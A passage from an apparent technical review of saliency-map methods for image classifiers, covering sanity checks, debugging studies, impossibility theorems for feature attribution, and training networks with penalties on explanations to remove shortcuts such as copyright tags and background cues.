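| SmoothGrad with 20% noise | 1 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty image (0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty meadow (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |

Only one row reveals that the network depends on grass, and an engineer would have to choose the right baseline to get it.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

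*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the minimal requirement that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

The first test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency map with the original at each stage. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained one.

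| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Map looks similar, but its signs are scrambled | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit is still highlighted |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The failure is consistent with Nie and colleagues' analysis, in which guided backpropagation mostly reproduces the input image.

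The third row of the table shows why looking at a map is a poor test. With integrated gradients, a bird remained recognisable after the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. Yet when they ranked the pixels by their signed attributions, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the image. For a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0 and therefore has an attribution of 0, so the digit's shape appears even if the gradient is random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures strikingly like some of the maps.

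### Whether the randomisation tests are fair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the maps for a trained network and a random one might both correctly highlight it. If the maps match, the saliency method may not be at fault.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object in their examples, and its maps clearly differed from a random network's. They presented example images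 but no summary scores, so their evidence shows that the method can respond to training but not how reliably it does.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test compares maps. A common measure is structural similarity (SSIM). If we leave out its brightness term and small constants, it compares two patches A and B by

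2·cov(A, B) / (var(A) + var(B))

If both variances are 1, this is the covariance. Two maps of unrelated noise score 0, the best possible result on this test, although noise explains nothing. Raw gradients are noisy, so part of their success may come from the noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain lake surface, the upper layers can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should be dark in both maps. When they randomised a layer of a ResNet, which has connections that skip over layers, the class scores themselves stayed correlated with the original scores.

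Binder et al. found that guided backpropagation and LRP did much better than gradients on another test, which blurs the highlighted regions first and measures how quickly the score falls. Binder and several of the co-authors had helped develop LRP, but their mathematical point about noise doesn't depend on which method they prefer.

The argument about lower layers doesn't fully explain the 2018 results, because guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. But the objections do limit what the tests can establish, since a method that passes may just be noisy, and the amount by which a map changes is a poor way to rank methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, so passing doesn't help much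 in choosing among them.

### Four kinds of fault

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether maps help to find the faults that engineers face in practice. It compared 15 attribution methods on four such faults, mostly using a network that tells birds from dogs.

To plant a shortcut, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if the matching animal were there. The saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds. Maps from 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the background, where 1 means identical. Maps from the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a second reference map, but this result is less impressive because the researchers built that reference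 partly from each method's own map of the empty background.

The maps were much less useful for the other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. The map for a mislabelled picture looked nearly the same as the map from a network trained with that picture's correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.
- **Damaged weights.** When they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, the maps from guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and some variants of LRP hardly changed.
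- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet. The gradient maps looked moderately like those of a network trained on clothing, with similarities of 0.57 to 0.70, although the two rankings of the pixels were unrelated.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the network's answers and one of three types of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one with a shortcut. With integrated-gradient maps, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the maps for the network with the shortcut highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it.

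Participants firmly rejected the networks with wrong labels (medians of 1, 2 and 1) because the answers were visibly wrong. A shortcut is harder to notice from the answers, since they can all be right. Everyone in the study saw maps, so we can't tell from the ratings how people would have done without them.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In the 2020 tests, the researchers knew where the shortcut was and checked whether the maps highlighted it, but an engineer usually doesn't know this. Adebayo and colleagues tested the engineer's situation in 2022, in the study with the hospital tag on children's hand X-rays. As the first section explained, a map can't mark a tag that is absent from the image. The study also included two other planted shortcuts, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

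Another test, for false alarms, compared maps from two networks on images with the tag added. One network depended on the tag, and the other was sound and ignored it. The table shows how closely each map matched an ideal map marking only the tag.

| Method | Hand: dependent | Hand: sound | Knee: dependent | Knee: sound | Dogs: dependent | Dogs: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
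| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the gradient map of the network without the fault matched the tag slightly better than that of the faulty one. The maps may highlight the tag's sharp edges whether or not the network uses the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a working network was faulty. No method reliably revealed the dependence on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

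Two hundred people then rated dog classifiers on a similar scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told half of them about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept chosen by the user, or a list of the most influential training examples. A control group saw only the network's answers. These are the median ratings:

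| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty network. The maps were of some use. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, those with SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, while the control group gave it a 4. The medians were also 3 and 4 among people who had been warned, but that difference was not statistically significant. However, a 3 is a neutral rating and would hardly stop a hospital from using the network.

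*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Both positions could be right if maps from sound and faulty networks differ measurably but a person with only one network can't recognise the difference.

The horse classifier and the COVID-19 networks are consistent with these results, because in both cases the cue was visible in the images that the researchers examined, and they confirmed its effect by editing the images. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise engineers who want to confirm that a network uses a visible cue to compute maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class that the cue predicts. None of these studies reports how often maps uncover unsuspected faults in ordinary use, but the controlled results suggest that they rarely do.

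### What attributions cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can't reliably answer some basic questions. A method is linear if, when a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function stood alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

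Three small networks each take one input x and output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the example x = 1. Completeness therefore requires the attribution to x to be 1 in all three.

| Network | Attribution at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

Raising x a little increases the first output, reduces the second and leaves the third alone. Nobody could tell which from the attribution. The proof extends this idea to many features:

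1. Choose how the output should behave near the example as one feature changes: rising, falling or flat.
2. Let the network depend only on that feature. Its attribution must then be the output at the example minus the average output over the baseline.
3. Bend the function further away, where the baseline lies, until that average produces whatever attribution we want.
4. Do the same for the opposite behaviour near the example. The two networks now have the same attribution, so no rule that uses only the attribution can distinguish them.

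Step 3 requires a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood of the example, and a type of network flexible enough to take these shapes, such as an ordinary ReLU network.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that answers yes or no, for example to "does this feature affect the output here?" Sensitivity is the chance of a correct yes, and specificity the chance of a correct no, each for the network on which the test does worst. The theorem says that

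specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

This is a practical danger because people do use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. The theorem shows that a value near zero doesn't imply this.

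Because the theorem concerns the worst case, trained networks could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well each explanation method answered two questions about changes within 10% of a feature's range: whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple surrogate near the example, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image experiments treated single pixels as features, while people usually want to know about whole objects.

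The theorem does not apply to some questions. All these methods describe a linear network correctly. The gradient also gives the right answer about a sufficiently small change, as it did for grass in the meadow.

For larger changes, an engineer can make the change and run the network. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. According to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials would detect this with over 90% probability. Ten features that may interact would need about 20,000 trials, and if the number keeps growing at that rate, 20 features would need about 200 million. Removing a copyright tag from a photograph takes much less work, because the engineer already has a suspect and can treat the whole tag as one feature.

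*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a newer theorem about features that carry the same information. Suppose two measurements always agree in the data. One network may use the first and another the second, with equal accuracy. The theorem shows that no ranking of the features can be faithful to each network, stable from one network to the next, and complete (here meaning that it orders every pair of features). The proof takes four lines, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. If an engineer retrains a network and gets a different map, both maps may therefore be accurate, because the two networks may use different features.

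### Newer tests, on transformers

Researchers designed most of these methods for convolutional networks, and the results may not carry over to vision transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using 1,000 images. For each network, it ranked the methods by how often the map's brightest point fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

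The box also made the maps look more precise than they were. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on a transformer called Swin-B, but a random point would score 0.61 because the boxes are large. When Nishankar and colleagues used the exact outline of the object instead, 51% of Grad-CAM's attribution fell inside it. No method exceeded 60% on any network, compared with 18% for a random map. On EfficientViT-B2, the figure for Grad-CAM was 27%. That network mixes information from the whole image at every position, so a position in its last layer may no longer correspond to the same place in the photograph.

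These scores measure plausibility, since a faithful map of a network that relies on the background should highlight the background. Nishankar and colleagues also measured fidelity, by changing random sets of pixels and checking whether the output changed in line with the pixels' attributions. The average scores were all between −0.072 and 0.085, where 1 would be perfect, and the differences between methods were no larger than expected by chance. Each trial changed only 224 pixel positions, less than half a per cent of the image, so the test may have been too weak to detect anything.

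A test with larger pieces gave clearer results. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and blanks them one by one, once from most to least important according to the map and once in reverse. The score is the difference between the average outputs in the two runs, so a random map would score about 0. On ImageNet, the study's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38, LRP scored 0.34, and attention rollout, which traces the network's attention weights through its layers, scored 0.27. All three scores are above 0, so these maps contain information about which patches matter to a transformer.

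The two results differ partly because the tests differ. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that such scores depend on the size of the pieces, on what replaces them, and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one. It also cites an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the most highlighted pixels, retrained the network, and found that several methods were little better than random rankings.

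### Acting on a map, and training on one

A saliency map can be a good reason to run an experiment. If it highlights a tag, the engineer can remove the tag, add it to other images, and replace other patches of the same size as a control. Comparing the map with one from a network known to be sound, if such a network exists, helps to rule out a false alarm. A map that highlights only the object is much weaker evidence, because the network may depend on something that the method misses or that the image doesn't contain.

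Errors in a saliency map matter more during training, because nobody checks the map before it is used to update the network. Suppose we penalise the cow detector whenever its gradient map highlights grass. On photographs of meadows, the gradient for grass is already zero, so the penalty is zero too and the network keeps rejecting cows on sand. The penalty would have an effect only on photographs with little grass, so it would do nothing if annotators had drawn masks only for cows in meadows.

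Guided backpropagation would be a poor target for another reason. If its maps hardly change with the weights of the upper layers, the penalty hardly changes either, so gradient descent gets almost no signal for correcting those layers.

With the right baseline, integrated gradients would reveal the network's reliance on the grass, but a network can also satisfy a penalty on these attributions without ignoring the feature. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 at both the baseline x = 0 and x = 1, so its attribution at x = 1 is 0, but raising x to 1.2 lowers the output to −0.4. Training images with many different values of x would make this harder, because the attribution is zero for all of them only if the function is flat. But a clean map after such training is weak evidence that the network has been repaired, because the training optimised the map itself. The engineer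 still has to change the cue in new images and check whether the network's answer changes.

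## Penalising wrong explanations in the training loss

If a network relies on the wrong part of an image, an engineer can add a penalty based on its saliency map to the training loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) did this in *Right for the Right Reasons* with the simplest saliency map, the gradient with respect to the input. A person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and the loss penalises any gradient there.

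### The loss and one training step

Ross and colleagues minimise

L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk·log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary label error. For training example n, y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k. The second term is the penalty on explanations. In the rationale mask A, A_nd is 1 if input d of example n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term penalises only the gradients at marked inputs. The third term is weight decay, which keeps the weights θ small.

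The loss shrinks gradients at irrelevant inputs but has no term that enlarges them at relevant ones. Even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

A simplified horse detector shows how the penalty works. As before, s stands for the horse-like shape and t for the copyright tag. The probability of "horse" is

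p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_s·s + w_t·t))

A training photograph of a horse has s = t = 1. Both weights start at 1, and the mask marks the tag as irrelevant. Then p = 0.881 and the label error is −log p = 0.127. The two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p, and the slope of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to t is (1 − 2p)·w_t = −0.76. Its square is 0.58, so with λ₁ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.116. Without weight decay, one step of size 1 gives:

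| | Shape weight | Tag weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the label error | −0.119 | −0.119 |
| Slope of the penalty | 0.064 | 0.296 |
| Total slope | −0.055 | 0.177 |
| After the step | 1.055 | 0.823 |
| After a step without the penalty | 1.119 | 1.119 |

The label error alone raises both weights equally, because the shape and the tag are equally good evidence in this photograph. The penalty reverses the change in the tag's weight. It also makes the shape's weight grow more slowly, because a less confident network has a smaller penalty. The penalty is zero at p = 0.5, however large the tag's weight is.

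Engineers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by measuring accuracy on validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut, because accuracy would then be highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the label error, as in the example. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a far larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

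*Right for Better Reasons* (2021) argues that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary, so it constrains influence functions instead. These functions estimate how much each training example affected an answer.

### A grey square that gives away the digit

Ross and colleagues' best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Every image has a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so it is 255 for a 0 and 30 for a 9. In the test images, the brightness is random.

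A small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test. Training with a mask that marked the squares as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to about 96%. This was an easy case, because the mask was exact and the network could use the digit's shape instead of the square.

Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs. Ross and colleagues made pictures of 5 × 5 pixels that could be classified by either of two rules, which always gave the same answer. One rule was whether the four corners all had the same colour, and the other was whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule, and it needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. When they marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant,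 it needed fewer than 100. Marking the corners as irrelevant instead made the network switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 masks, or 50 when every training batch included some of the masked pictures.

### A series of models without masks

When nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train a first model normally and mark the inputs where its gradients are at least 67% of the maximum. They train a second model with these marks as its mask, add the inputs that meet the same threshold in the second model, and train a third with the larger mask. Each new model has to find a different way to predict the labels.

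On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits, but by the end of the series some models were using the grey squares again. On the 5 × 5 pictures, the first two models learned the two rules. The third could use neither and did no better than chance.

A person still has to choose a model from the series, because several may do equally well on data that contain the shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest showing these models to an expert. The expert makes one decision instead of providing thousands of masks, but has to understand the explanations well enough to make it.

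### Correcting a plant-disease classifier

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, made the correction interactive. The network shows a person an example, along with its answer and a heatmap. If the answer is right but the heatmap highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part, and training continues with the correction.

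The program can use the marks in the gradient penalty, or it can make counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but random values in the marked part. Schramowski and colleagues compared the two methods on pictures of clothing with grey squares like those in Decoy MNIST, using a simulated person who always marked the squares correctly. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 85% with the penalty, 82% with one counterexample per image and 85% with three. Three counterexamples per image therefore worked as well as the penalty, without including an explanation in the training loss.

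The harder task was to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet. The data were 2,410 images of small discs cut from leaves, each lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. The camera recorded many wavelengths, including some beyond the visible range. A network classified the discs as healthy or infected with 99% accuracy, which made the researchers suspicious. Heatmaps showed that for infected discs it relied on the agar, even where the disc had visible disease spots. The agar under infected discs reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones.

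A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification. Schramowski and colleagues then simulated the interaction by giving every image a mask that marked everything except the leaf. They replaced the background in the test images to see whether the network still depended on it. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) in per cent.

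| Background in the test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Average colour of the background | 81 | 87 |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

The penalised network did worse on the original images but much better when it could no longer use the agar. The ordinary network did no better than guessing in the last row. Blanking out the agar before training would be a simpler way to use the same masks, and a useful comparison. Schramowski and colleagues argue that interaction has an advantage over such preprocessing because the person can examine the network's reasons first and does not need to know the right ones beforehand.

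The penalty worked less well with ordinary colour images of the same leaves. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the network kept using the background, even when the researchers varied λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000. The successful network had mainly used wavelengths that a colour image lacks. Penalising one cue works only if the input contains another that training can find.

Schramowski and colleagues also returned to the copyright tag on horse photographs. They trained VGG-16 on five classes, and its heatmaps highlighted the tag, unlike those of the deep network in the original study. After training with the penalty, the heatmaps no longer highlighted it, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss was to be expected, because the test images had the same tags. But the drop amounts to about 39 of the 782 test images, and if a fifth of the images showed horses and a fifth of those had a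 tag, only about 31 were tagged. The penalty may therefore have also harmed predictions on images without tags.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition. This method follows a chosen group of pixels through the network and splits the class score into two parts:

score = β + γ

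Here β is the contribution of the group and γ is everything else. Their method, CDEP, penalises the difference between β and a target, which is zero for a group that should not matter. It can penalise the joint effect of many pixels, and it does not need to differentiate a gradient.

They tested it on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,282 showed cancer. As in Anders and colleagues' medical example, the shortcut was coloured patches (plasters), which appeared beside about half of the harmless lesions but none of the cancers. A program made the masks by dividing each photograph into regions and marking those whose colour was far from typical white skin. This takes little effort, but it would need new rules for other skin tones.

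The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, after discarding images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
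| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP scored highest, but simply discarding the training images with patches, which requires only knowing which images have one, gave at least half of the improvement in three of the four columns. CDEP scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher than discarding, averaged over three runs. The data contain no cancers with a patch beside them, so this most dangerous case could not be tested.

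The gradient penalty did much worse than no penalty. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate for it, and they could not search widely for better settings. On Decoy MNIST, where they could search widely, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, compared with 97.2% for CDEP.

In another test, the network could use colour as a shortcut because each digit had its own colour in training. The test images had inverted colours. A mask cannot separate shape from colour here, because both belong to the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues instead used CDEP to reduce the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. This is still poor for digits, and Rieger and colleagues point out that removing the colour before training would easily solve the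 problem.

These penalties also make training slower. On Decoy MNIST, one pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1 with CDEP. CDEP takes less computation than the gradient penalty when an engineer retrains only the last layers of a network, as Rieger and colleagues did for the skin photographs.

### Boxes and points as cheaper masks

Drawing an exact outline takes much longer than drawing a rectangle. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether rectangles, or bounding boxes, are good enough. They trained networks on PASCAL VOC, the source of the horse photographs, and on MS COCO, another large collection, and compared several penalties. Their own, the Energy loss, rewards

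(positive attribution inside the box) / (positive attribution in the whole image)

An older alternative, the L1 loss, also pushes the attribution to fill the box evenly, which is a problem because a box around a horse includes some grass between its legs. The Energy loss allows any distribution of attribution inside the box. Making the boxes up to 50% larger hardly affected results with the Energy loss, while the L1 loss did markedly worse with larger boxes.

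Very few boxes were enough to change the maps. With boxes on 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images, or 25 photographs, the share of attribution inside the box rose by up to 23 points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. But the Energy loss optimises this share, so the increase mainly shows that the maps became more plausible. Some networks also classified slightly better, by up to 1.4 points, but in general there was a trade-off between classifying well and keeping attribution inside the box. The surroundings of an object are as informative in the test photographs as in the training ones, so a network that ignores them loses useful information.

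Guidance helped classification more when the backgrounds became misleading. In the training pictures of the Waterbirds-100 dataset, every landbird appears against land and every waterbird against water. In the test pictures, either bird can appear against either background. Rao and colleagues again used boxes on 1% of the training images. They trained some networks to name the bird, guiding them towards it, and others to name the background, guiding them towards the area outside the box. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

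| Training | Bird: waterbirds on land | Bird: all images | Background: waterbirds on land | Background: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

The Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 12.7 percentage points, using bounding boxes on 1% of the images. The network still misclassified over 40% of these birds.

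Annotators can save more effort by responding to the network's explanations during training. Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026), in *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance*, start without masks. An expert looks at the current explanations and marks points where they highlight something irrelevant, and the program estimates the relevant area from these points. Moazen and colleagues report that this method needed fewer interactions than methods that had complete masks, and matched or exceeded them in both performance and explanation quality. The expert was simulated, so the study does not show how long a person would take or how often they would mark the wrong point.

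The next section looks at whether these penalties change what a network relies on.

### Where new information can come from

In the cases with masks, a person supplied something that the labels did not contain, even if it was only a rule about colours. There is a general reason why explanations cannot replace this contribution. A program calculates an attribution from the network's weights and an input, and training calculated those weights from data and random starting values. The attribution can therefore depend on the true labels only through the data. In the notation of information theory,

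I(T; a) ≤ I(T; D)

where T is the true rule for labelling inputs, a is the attribution, and D is all the data used in training together with the input being explained. I(T; a) measures how much the attribution reveals about the rule. The inequality says that no calculation on the data, however elaborate, can reveal more about the rule than the data do.

In the Waterbirds-100 training pictures, "waterbird" and "water background" always occur together, so the labels fit perfectly whether the task is to classify the bird or the background. For a waterbird on land, the network trained without boxes gave the bird's class 43.4% of the time and the background's class 56.6%. A heatmap could show which part of the picture the network had used, but not whether that was the right part. Rao and colleagues used the boxes to specify the right part, and this improved results on whichever task they chose.

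The amount of missing information can be very small. If only two rules fit the data and they are equally likely, one yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between them. The plant physiologist's judgement that the agar never matters was one such answer. This may be why a few dozen masks or boxes can have a large effect, since most additional ones would repeat the same information.

New information can also come from more data, such as pictures in which the shortcut fails, or from a network that someone else trained on other data. An attribution can help a person decide what data to collect. For example, the horse heatmaps revealed a tag that nobody had suspected.

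The inequality limits how much information an explanation can hold, but not how much easier it can make learning. Training often misses good solutions that the data support. In the slides for a 2017 talk, Ross and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier of huskies and wolves. Training easily finds a solution that detects snow, while one that compares the animals' faces fits the data better but is much harder to find. A penalty calculated from the network's own explanations could steer training away from the snow without adding information about the labels. The series of models on Decoy MNIST worked this way. The shapes of the digits had been in the data all along, and blocking the grey square led training to solutions that used them.

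### Gains without human feedback

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, tested a method in which a network improves with the help of its own explanations. It uses two models, a learner and a critic. In the version for ordinary image classifiers, both are convolutional networks:

1. Train the learner to classify images.
2. Compute an attribution map for each of its answers.
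3. Train the critic to name the class from the map alone.
4. Retrain the learner to classify the images correctly and to produce maps that the critic can classify.

In a second version, the learner recognises concepts such as a bird's wing colour, and the critic ranks logical rules built from these concepts. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for the first version on the two MNIST datasets and for the second version on the others. ChestMNIST contains small chest X-rays, CLEVR-Hans3 contains computer-drawn objects, and CUB-10 contains photographs of birds.

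| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary training | With self-explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| ChestMNIST | 1,600 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| ChestMNIST | 78,000 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 180 | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 9,000 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| CUB-10 | 100 | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| CUB-10 | 300 | 93.1 | 96.3 |

Accuracy rose in seven of the eight rows. Stammer and colleagues also replaced the critic with one that guessed at random. On 150 bird photographs, the random critic gave 87.2% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training (87.1%), while the real critic gave 93.1%. On 3,000 digits, the random critic lowered accuracy slightly. The content of the feedback therefore mattered, unlike in Shrestha and colleagues' experiment, where random image regions worked as well as relevant ones.

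These gains don't contradict the information argument, because the critic learns from the same labels as the learner. The method extracts more from the labels by favouring solutions whose explanations differ clearly between classes.

The result on Decoy MNIST is more surprising. Test accuracy rose from 63.5% to 79.0%, although both models were trained only on images with the misleading square. The labels gave no reason to prefer the digit to the square, so the preference must have come from the method, probably from the type of explanation. The maps show where the important pixels are. The square's brightness indicates the class, but its corner is random, so a map that highlights only the square's position gives the critic much less information about the class than a map that follows the strokes of a digit.

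If so, the method should fail when the map looks the same for the shortcut and the real feature. Stammer and colleagues found this with coloured digits, where the important pixels trace the digit whether the network uses its colour or its shape. The method slightly reduced accuracy, from 59.3% to 57.6%. When the critic had images in which colour no longer predicted the digit, accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training on the same data. The researchers' choice of map had acted as an assumption about the task that was wrong in this case.

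They also tried the method on a model that answers questions about photographs. In a single run, accuracy rose from 85.05% with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.73%. The critic was a pretrained language model, so in this case new information could have come from its training text.

### When written explanations help

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, studied the same problem for people's written explanations of why an example has its label. They distinguish three ways to use an explanation: as an extra target that the model learns to produce, as an extra input, or as a constraint on the model's weights. They call the last a prior, and the gradient penalty is an example. Among the studies they reviewed, those that used written explanations as targets found no improvement in the task itself.

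One experiment tested explanations as inputs on an artificial task. Each example is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. A code at the start of the list determines which two numbers to compare. There are 500 codes, with ten training examples each. The explanation for each example gives the numbers that belong to its code. For a new list, the model retrieves explanations written for earlier examples and reads them along with the list.

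Without explanations, the language model RoBERTa scored about 62% after training on 5,000 examples. Retrieving explanations raised this to over 98%. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, the model reached only 87%. Hase and Bansal point out that a model could in principle learn what each code means from the labelled lists alone. The explanations helped because retrieving a meaning is much easier than working it out, and the information argument does not rule out this kind of gain.

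They list six conditions for this to work:

- The model can infer something useful more easily with the explanation than without it.
- An easily computed feature, such as the code, links each new example to the right explanations.
- Explanations for some examples are relevant to others.
- The model can learn how to interpret them.
- The classifier is reasonably good before the retrieval system starts to learn.
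- The retrieval system is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.

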